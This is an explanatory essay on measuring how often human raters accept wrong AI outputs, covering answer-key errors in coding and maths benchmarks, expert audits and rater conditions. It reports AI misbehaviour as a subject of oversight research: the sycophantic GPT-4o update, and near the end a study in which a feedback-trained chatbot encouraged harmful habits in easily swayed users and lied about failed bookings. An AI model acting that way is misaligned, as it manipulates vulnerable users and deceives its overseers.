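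In a training experiment, the tests behind the training signal correspond to the visible tests. A suite of 34 tests may therefore be much weaker than it looks if most of them fail only programs that the training signal would have rejected anyway. Whether a test counts as reachable depends on which wrong solutions the researcher has collected, so a test that looks useless may still catch a wrong program missing from that collection. Gozel's evidence is also limited to four small tasks, and the author is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The tests, broken programs and rescoring script are public, so others can repeat the checks.

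One way to check answer keys that aren't made of code is to look for questions on which many models agree with one another but disagree with the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. Of the 998 flags that got a verdict, the key was wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Agreement among models is therefore a reason to look up the answer, but isn't enough to justify changing the key.

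*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports better results from a statistical method, first developed for exams, that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of those it did not flag. The paper also found that later benchmarks copy errors from earlier ones, so two benchmarks that agree may share a source.

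Models can help check the answer key, but they miss errors too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of models found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found in one group of images, but almost none of those in another group.

### How often respected keys were wrong

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the earlier set, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

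They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the statement left out. One statement described a single bug in a number-theory function, but its tests checked fixes for three.

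The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody re-examined the other 362. Overly strict tests are less likely among the 362, since o3 reliably solved those problems. Tests that let wrong programs through could be common there, and an audit of failures would not find them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation later in the year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers OpenAI's review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced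 engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The two reviews differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Engineers named this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. The best pass rate is further evidence that some broken tasks are easy to pass. It had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing at least one task in ten despite its fault. Either the tests were too weak or the models got the missing details from somewhere else.

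The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was no more reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out that June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The 2024 and 2026 rates are not strictly comparable, because the dataset had grown and some corrections may have been minor, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the earlier reviewers missed most of the errors.

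Errors can occur in the grading program or the problem statement as well as in the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two corrections from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have been right. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI had to run the models again. It also found a misstated public problem that several models had solved correctly as written.

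Errors are common in less demanding benchmarks too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, contain errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a collection of scanned documents that models sort by type. A model can match one published score on that collection, 98.8%, only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

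### What key errors do to the false positive rate

Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, and that neither rate ever changes. Suppose also that the key marks 3% of right outputs as wrong, as an overly strict test would, and makes no other mistakes. The outputs that the key calls wrong are then a mixture of truly wrong outputs and some right ones, and raters accept most of the right ones. If c is the share of outputs that are truly right:

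apparent false positive rate = (0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × 0.03 × c) / ((1 − c) + 0.03 × c)

For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| Truly right | Wrong outputs (accepted) | Right outputs marked wrong (accepted) | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 (800) | 180 (162) | 962 of 4,180, or 23% |
| 80% | 2,000 (400) | 240 (216) | 616 of 2,240, or 28% |
| 90% | 1,000 (200) | 270 (243) | 443 of 1,270, or 35% |
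| 95% | 500 (100) | 285 (257) | 357 of 785, or 45% |

As the model improves from 60% to 95% correct, the apparent false positive rate nearly doubles, although the raters haven't changed. Wrong outputs become scarce while right outputs mislabelled as wrong become slightly more common, until the mislabelled outputs make up over a third of what the key marks as wrong. The true positive rate stays at 90%, because every output this key marks as right is right. To a developer, raters would appear to accept more wrong outputs and no more right ones, which is the same pattern that misled raters produce. If the key marked 10% of right outputs as wrong, the apparent rate would rise from 29% to 66%.

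Key errors raise the apparent false positive rate only slightly when a model is right about half to three quarters of the time. Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading model improved from 49% to 72% correct, and a 3% key error would raise its apparent false positive rate only from 22% to 25%. Key errors also can't explain the increases that Wen and colleagues found on the reading task. They compared both models on the same two-option questions, so any key error would have reversed the marking of both models' answers. Such errors would have affected both rates, but could not have produced a rise of 23 or 24 points if the raters' real rates had stayed the same.

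A developer can correct for the problem by rechecking a random sample of the outputs that the key marks wrong. If a share m of them turn out to be right, then:

true false positive rate = (apparent rate − m × true positive rate) / (1 − m)

For the 95% correct case in the table, m is 285 of 785, or about 36%, and the formula gives the original 20%. Only the 785 outputs marked wrong, out of 10,000, need sampling.

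Errors are harder to notice when the key marks wrong outputs as right. Suppose raters accept 20 of 100 wrong programs, and the key mistakenly passes ten of those 20. Only 90 programs are then counted as wrong, of which raters accepted ten, so the false positive rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. This is likely to happen in practice, because a thin test suite can miss a subtle bug for the same reason a rater does. The most misleading outputs would then be missing from the count, and rechecking the outputs marked wrong would never find them. A developer would have to recheck some of the outputs marked right, or write more reachable checks.

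### Where keys run out

Answer keys exist mostly where checking is easy. FrontierMath includes only problems whose answers a program can verify, which leaves out proofs, the main thing that research mathematicians write. Epoch AI describes checking proofs in ordinary language as extremely labour-intensive. One alternative is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. However, if the problem is translated into Lean incorrectly, a proof can pass the check without solving the original problem. Epoch AI's collection of problems for Lean has 68 problems, of which 50 already had translations. AI translated the other 18, and Epoch AI warns that those translations may contain errors.

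Where there is no such check, experts have to read the work. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a test in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. AI models solved at least six between them, but the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. For another test, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that graders spent two days at Harvard on a review that normally takes half a year or more. Some solutions still fell on the borderline between a fixable flaw and a failure.

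Even there, experts could judge most of the work, which may not be possible for tasks beyond any expert. The same difficulty affects essays, advice and research summaries, which developers train on approval because no automatic check exists. When there is an answer key, developers can often train on correctness directly and need raters less. A false positive rate measured on reading questions or short programs therefore comes from the tasks where raters have the most to check an answer against, and the rate on other tasks could well be higher.

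## Auditing rated outputs with experts when there is no answer key

Essays, advice and research summaries have no answer key, but a developer can estimate how many are right through an expert audit, in which specialists re-examine a sample. The specialists need more time, information or tools than the raters had, since otherwise they are only a second group of raters.

### The procedure

1. Sort the rated outputs into those that raters approved and those they rejected, and draw a random sample from each group.
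2. Mix the two samples and hide the raters' verdicts, so that experts can't defer to them.
3. Give the experts a written standard for what counts as wrong, along with the sources and tools that the raters lacked.
4. Have at least two experts judge each output separately and write down their reasons before they talk to each other.
5. Bring in a third expert to settle disagreements, and keep the original verdicts on file.
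6. Scale each sample back up to the size of the group it came from.

Suppose raters approved 8,000 of 10,000 outputs. Experts audit 400 of the approved outputs and 100 of the rejected ones.

| Raters' verdict | Outputs | Audited | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,000 | 400 | 60 (15%) | 1,200 |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 1,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 130 | 2,600 |

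An estimated 2,600 outputs are wrong, so correctness is 74%, against an approval rate of 80%. Raters approved 1,200 of those 2,600, which makes the false positive rate 46%. In general, if A and R are the shares of outputs that raters approved and rejected, and a and r are the shares that experts find wrong in each group:

correctness = 1 − (A × a + R × r)

false positive rate = (A × a) / (A × a + R × r)

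The true positive rate comes from the same table. About 7,400 outputs are right and raters approved 6,800 of them, or 92%.

The 15% and the 46% are easy to confuse. The first is the share of approved outputs that are wrong, and the second is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. A developer who looked only at the 15%, or at the six-point gap between approval and correctness, might think the raters were doing well, even though they had missed nearly half of the errors.

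The scaling matters whenever the samples are not proportional to the group sizes. If experts had audited 200 outputs from each group and found the same percentages, they would have marked 30 approved and 140 rejected outputs wrong. Pooling the 400 without scaling would give a correctness of 57.5% and a false positive rate of 18%, both far from the correct values.

Sampling error also makes these estimates less precise than they look. With 500 audited outputs, the 95% range is roughly 71% to 77% for correctness and 40% to 53% for the false positive rate. About three quarters of the uncertainty in the false positive rate comes from the approved group, so a developer with money for more audits should spend most of it on approved outputs.

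### Why the rejected outputs have to be in the sample

It is tempting to audit only what raters approved, since those are the outputs that training rewards. But the false positive rate is a share of all wrong outputs, and some of them are in the rejected pile. The same finding of 1,200 wrong approved outputs fits very different raters:

| Wrong outputs among the 2,000 rejected | All wrong outputs | False positive rate |
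|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 38% |
| 1,400 | 2,600 | 46% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 75% |
| 0 | 1,200 | 100% |

In the last row, raters approved every wrong output and rejected only right ones. Auditing approved outputs alone can't rule that out.

The share of approved outputs that are wrong can also fall while raters get worse at spotting errors. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, raters approved 55, and 15 of those (27%) were wrong. Suppose that after more training the model is right on 80 of the 100, and raters accept half of its wrong outputs while still accepting 80% of the right ones. They then approve 74, and ten of those (14%) are wrong. Someone who audited only approved outputs would see the error rate fall by about half and could miss that the raters had become much worse at catching errors.

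### Maintainers reviewing code that had passed its tests

The largest audit described here is of software, although it checked verdicts from automated tests, not raters. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, the latest of them Claude 4.5 Sonnet, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers either accepted each fix or asked for changes, giving as the main reason that the fix didn't work, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor.

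METR mixed the AI-written fixes with 47 that humans had written and the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers where each fix came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes. METR took that rate as a measure of how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were, and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which fixes passed the tests. About half of the fixes that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also checked whether seeing several fixes for the same problem made the maintainers harsher or more lenient as they went along, and found no sign that it did.

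The design departs from the procedure above in three ways. Only one maintainer reviewed each fix, so there was no second verdict to compare with the first. Maintainers saw very few of the fixes that had failed the tests. They also knew the verdict under audit, since they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and METR therefore told them that the fixes had passed tests. This may have made them more trusting, in which case the real gap is larger.

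METR's appendix uses "false positive rate" for a share of the passing fixes, so it corresponds to the 15% in the worked example, not the 46%. The equivalent of the 46% can be roughly estimated. About 56 of every 100 attempts passed the tests, and by the adjusted figures 24 of those were not good enough to merge. If the 44 that failed were also not good enough to merge, the tests passed 24 of 68 unmergeable fixes, a false positive rate of about 35%.

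METR assumed that every failing fix deserved to fail. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but METR had not picked those 31 at random. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject valid solutions, which is a reason to expect more such cases. If ten of the 44 failures were mergeable, the false positive rate would be 24 of 58, or 41%. Reviewing a random sample of a hundred failing fixes would have settled the question with little work.

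"Not mergeable" is also a harsher verdict than "wrong". An earlier and much smaller review, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows how the choice between them changes the result. METR staff examined 15 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at real programming tasks. Four had passed the hidden tests and 11 had failed. None of the 15 was ready to merge, so by that standard the tests passed four of 15 bad attempts, or 27%. But the core function was wrong in only 12, all 11 failures and one of the passes, so by function alone the tests passed one of 12 bad attempts, or 8%. Most of the other complaints about the passing attempts concerned missing tests, documentation and formatting. Fifteen attempts are too few to trust either percentage, but the attempts and reviewers were the same for both, so the difference comes only from the standard. If raters were asked whether a program works, experts should answer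 that question too, and record complaints about style separately.

### Researchers grading AI work on their own questions

Research papers have no equivalent of the tests that come with code. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus extra computing for experiments, to write its own paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so already knew the questions well, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

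They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. One question was how to detect, without labelled data, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new inputs. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original, called this "a huge leap". A reader who had never tried to build such a detector might well have mistaken the negative result for careful science.

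Experts who have already worked on a question are well qualified to audit answers to it, since their view of the answer doesn't depend on the output under review, but their prior work is also a source of bias. The reviewers had their own preferred approach, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and that one core member co-wrote one of the original papers and took part in the reviewing. They published the reviews so that others can check them. The scores were so low and the failings so basic that a blind reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too, but a closer case would need blind review.

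The agents also sent their drafts to AI judges. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts. The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of good judgement, because the study had only two papers and both deserved rejection. A judge that rejects everything would have done equally well. Measuring how well raters or AI judges perform requires correct outputs as well as incorrect ones.

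### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case in which approval and expert opinion disagreed involved no formal audit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the update came to be released.

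Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, which generally looked good, and A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new model and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

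OpenAI therefore had to weigh positive numbers against a vague unease, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early usage had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces an explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

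OpenAI doesn't spell this out, but the A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of reaction that the update had started training on. If training teaches a model to get thumbs-up clicks, a test that counts them will tend to favour it even if its answers haven't improved.

This episode doesn't give us a false positive rate, because OpenAI published no count of bad answers that users approved. It also doesn't establish that anyone's judgement got worse, since users may have enjoyed the flattery without believing it. It does show that expert doubts carry little weight when they come as impressions. An expert audit of a few hundred conversations, half with a thumbs-up and half with a thumbs-down, would have replaced "slightly off" with a percentage to compare with the A/B results. The experts' written reasons would have mattered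 as much as their verdicts, because nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release if qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations and, for some updates, an early testing phase with volunteers.

### When experts disagree

Experts disagree even about work they know well. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Conference reviewers are often poorly matched to the papers they get, so experts in a well-run audit should agree more often, but not always.

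In *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury et al., 2026), two authors independently checked a small set of answers to scientific and mathematical problems without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 42 of 49 judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. On the reference answers, they agreed in 8 of 12 cases, but the kappa was only 0.14. Two people who both judge most answers correct will often agree by chance, and for the reference answers chance alone would have produced agreement about 61% of the time.

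Yang and colleagues left eight disagreements unsettled and recalculated their main result as if every objection from a single reader had been correct. The result barely changed. Any audit can run the same check. In the worked example, suppose the experts disagreed on 20 of the 340 approved outputs counted as right. If all 20 are wrong, then 80 of the 400 approved outputs are wrong, correctness falls from 74% to 70%, and the false positive rate rises from 46% to 53%. Publishing both ends of each range is more honest than having a third expert break the ties, which hides the dispute.

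Disagreement between experts doesn't reveal whether they are too strict or too lenient overall. METR's trick of mixing in work already known to be good measures strictness. Suppose experts accept a share s of right outputs and a share w of wrong ones, and that they accept a share q of everything they see. Then:

correctness = (q − w) / (s − w)

METR's adjustment, q divided by 0.68, is this formula with w set to zero, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad fix. In METR's illustration, a model whose fixes are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad fixes, the correct score would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. To measure w, an auditor needs outputs known to be bad, and can make them by planting errors.

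The 68% baseline may be too high because, as METR notes, maintainers could have recognised the human-written fixes, which were already part of their projects. If recognition made them more generous, the gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points. METR also found that maintainers rated the human-written fixes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections concerned finishing touches that reasonable people disagree about.

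### What an audit costs

If each of the 500 outputs in the worked example takes an expert an hour, and two experts read each one, the audit takes 1,000 hours. That is more than six times the human work in Wen and colleagues' entire experiment. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many outputs, and so 4,000 hours. An hour is far too short for grading a research paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because each took days to grade.

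Developers can save expert time by having one expert judge the whole sample and a second judge only a random part of it, as Valjakka and colleagues did with 300 of their 900 answers. The two experts' level of agreement on that part shows how far to trust the first expert's verdicts. Giving experts less time per output is a worse way to save, because much of an expert's advantage over a rater comes from having more time.

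### When the experts are misled too

Experts can be misled by the same outputs as raters, particularly if training has favoured invented statistics or code that is hard to follow. Two experts can then agree and both be wrong. Suppose that in the worked example both experts had wrongly accepted the 20 approved outputs, so that neither disputed them. The true false positive rate would still be 53%, but the audit's estimate would be 46%, and the data would show no sign of a problem. The errors that experts miss are also likely to be ones that raters missed, so an audit will usually make raters look more accurate than they are.

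This matters most for comparisons over time. If training makes wrong outputs more convincing to experts as well as raters, the audited false positive rate may stay level while the true rate rises. An audit that finds a rise is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none, provided the experts have not become stricter.

Experts have some protection against persuasive errors if they work out an answer before they see the model's, as the researchers in the Kirgis study had in effect done over several months. Checking each cited source and running each program also helps, because a fabricated figure can be caught by looking it up. AI critics, models that point out possible errors, can direct experts to places worth checking, though they also miss some errors. Planting errors in the outputs gives only a rough measure of how much the experts miss.

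Re-auditing a small part of the sample with far more effort is a more direct test. If specialists spend a day on each of 40 outputs that earlier experts passed after an hour, and find six of them wrong, the first audit undercounted errors, and the six can be used to estimate by how much. If the extra time turns up no new errors, the experts may have found everything, or the remaining errors may be beyond their ability to detect. The second possibility would be one sign of an approaching capability threshold.

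## Setting up the raters

A developer can use an answer key or an expert audit to identify wrong outputs. The share of these that raters accept, called the false positive rate, depends on who the raters are and how they work. The rate that matters is the one for the raters whose judgements are used to train the model.

The main arm of a measurement should therefore draw raters from the same pool as training and give them the same time limit, documents, tools, instructions and pay. Raters in a comparison arm judge the same outputs under better conditions, such as more time or extra sources. If they catch errors that raters in the main arm accept, the developer learns how much the better conditions would help.

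Raters should be assigned to arms at random, and both arms should run at the same time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind that worked this way. The researchers split a pool of online workers into ten non-overlapping groups and gave nine of them different kinds of AI help. They also measured unassisted raters again instead of reusing an earlier result, because performance may vary with the time of day or week.

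### People, time and pay

Raters who know the subject are harder to fool. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether an AI model's answers to hard science questions were right. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, while people who said they could not solve the problem were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A developer who recruits specialists to stand in for generalist contractors will therefore overestimate how well the training raters judge answers.

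Screening raters also lowers the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues dropped readers who simply agreed with the model, and those readers are the most likely to accept a wrong answer. This is fair if the developer screens training raters in the same way, but misleading otherwise.

Practice helps too. Unassisted raters in Jain and colleagues' first wave judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, and the same pool reached 82.7% in a later wave. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to experience, but some of it may come from working more slowly. Raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and 13 in the later one (an average that includes raters with AI help).

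Giving raters more time should lower the false positive rate, up to the limit of their knowledge. For OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) hired contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The contractors still missed many bugs that researchers had paid people to insert. McAleese and colleagues blame short reviews most, then gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, then the difficulty of the bugs.

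Pay affects both effort and leniency. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so careless raters earned less. Training raters usually can't earn such a bonus, because nobody has an answer key for most of what they judge, so a measurement with accuracy bonuses may understate the false positive rate in training. A bonus can also reward leniency. If 90% of outputs are correct, a rater who accepts everything earns 90% of the bonus.

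### What raters see and how they answer

Raters judge badly when they can't see the evidence they need. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared human ratings of robot videos with benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.78 on simple tasks, such as pressing a button, but 0.36 on a set of tasks in which robots assist a patient. Success in those tasks can depend on contact force, which a video doesn't show. The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but the result is plausible. Raters who lack evidence guess more, and whether that raises the false positive rate depends on whether they accept or reject when they can't tell.

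Letting raters skip items can hide errors. If they skip the outputs they find hardest, the false positive rate covers only the easier ones. Contractors in the OpenAI study declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English, so skipping had little effect there. A developer should report how many wrong outputs raters skipped.

The answer scale also affects the measured false positive rate. Suppose raters mark 35 of 100 wrong outputs as right, 40 as wrong and 25 as "unsure". The false positive rate is 35% if "unsure" counts as rejection and 60% if it counts as acceptance. Wen and colleagues counted it as rejection, while Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake whether the sentence was true or false. A scale without a middle option forces unsure raters to guess. Palod and colleagues asked for a yes or no and then for confidence on a seven-point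 scale, which gives a clear acceptance rate and also records the raters' doubt.

Many training raters rank outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them. A ranking can't give a false positive rate, since the best of three wrong answers still comes first. The measurement then has to add a yes-or-no question, so here it can't copy training exactly.

### Blinding

Raters who know that an output comes from the newest model may trust it more, or look harder for faults. Four rules prevent most of this:

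- Raters never learn which checkpoint produced an output.
- No rater sees an item twice, or the same question answered by two checkpoints, since the first answer gives away something about the second.
- Each session mixes outputs from old and new checkpoints in random order.
- Nobody rates their own work. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

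The mixing rule protects against changes in the raters, because practice affects the ratings of old and new outputs alike when they share a session. Jain and colleagues' raters improved by 7.6 points between waves. If they had judged an early checkpoint in the first wave and a late one in the last, their improvement could have hidden an equal drop caused by more convincing errors.

Raters may still recognise a trained model by its style. To see whether this affects their ratings, a developer can ask them afterwards to guess which outputs came from the newer model, and check whether those who guessed well also rated differently. Removing the style isn't a solution, because the style may be what makes the wrong answers convincing.

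### An experiment on false trust

Another condition to copy from training is whether raters see a model's explanation, and what kind. Palod and colleagues tested five versions of this condition, using problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but not enough to solve most of the problems, and the researchers assumed they had no outside help. Each version had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers.

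Four of the eight answers were right. Palod and colleagues chose this 50% accuracy because raters who believed every answer from a nearly perfect model would look like good judges. But raters who see many wrong answers may become more suspicious than they would be in training, where most outputs may be right.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
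|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Palod and colleagues use "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It ranged from 40.9% when raters saw arguments on both sides to 47.3% when they saw only the answer.

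They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this in part, since the one-sided argument produced the highest false positive rate. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people discriminate as much as the two-sided arguments did. Each rate for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so even the largest gap between conditions, 11 points, could be due to chance.

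The raters' own opinion of the explanations was a poor guide to whether the explanations misled them, so a developer can't find this out by asking raters. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% when they didn't, although half of all the answers were wrong.

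### What AI critiques do to raters' errors

An AI critique that points out a real fault makes raters more likely to reject a wrong output, which lowers the false positive rate. A false criticism makes them more likely to reject a correct output, which lowers the true positive rate. If the tool also gives a verdict, raters may accept a wrong output because the tool approved it, which raises the false positive rate.

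In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early test published by OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People with these critiques found about 50% more flaws, and they caught the planted flaws in deliberately misleading summaries 50% more often. They took about as many flaws from the model as unassisted people found. This implies that they found only about half as many on their own as unassisted people did, so they may have been searching less.

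McAleese and colleagues moved to code in 2024, using a critic model based on GPT-4. The critic caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6%. The critic had already picked out the suspicious answers, so the comparison probably overstates how much a critique helps on a typical answer. There was also no answer key, so we can't tell how often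 a critique led a contractor to accept a fault that wasn't there.

Later work has tested people separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Jain and colleagues used 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, unassisted raters judged 71.3% of sentences correctly, and raters who saw its reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).

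Even this benefit disappeared as the raters improved. In the later wave, evidence alone made no significant difference to accuracy, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A developer who adopts an AI aid after one successful test should therefore repeat the test as the raters gain experience.

The newest of these studies, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), is no more encouraging about catching AI mistakes. People answered questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, with and without seeing its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Seeing these raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not significant.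 Splitting questions into parts and giving people the uncertain ones helped by 25 points on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used, but not at all on three datasets about spotting deception. Participants answered questions rather than rating outputs, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a false positive rate.

If raters use a critic during training, raters in the main arm should use it too, and those in the comparison arm should work without it. Both arms need correct outputs as well as incorrect ones.

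### Why an average can hide harm

The false positive rate averaged over all raters can stay nearly flat while a few of them are badly misled. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can produce this. They trained Llama 3, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

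In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about problems such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, and the chatbot's prompt described them as easily persuaded. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the prompt no longer described gameable users as easily persuaded.

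On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the 2% model scored about the same as the model before training. Adding safety training data improved benchmark scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filtering, a chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

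Suppose 2% of raters go from accepting 30% of wrong outputs to accepting 90%, while the rest stay at 30%. The average rises only to 31.2%, a change too small for any affordable study to detect. A panel of 35 raters picked at random has a 49% chance of including no one from that 2%, and screening out people who agree with everything makes that chance higher.

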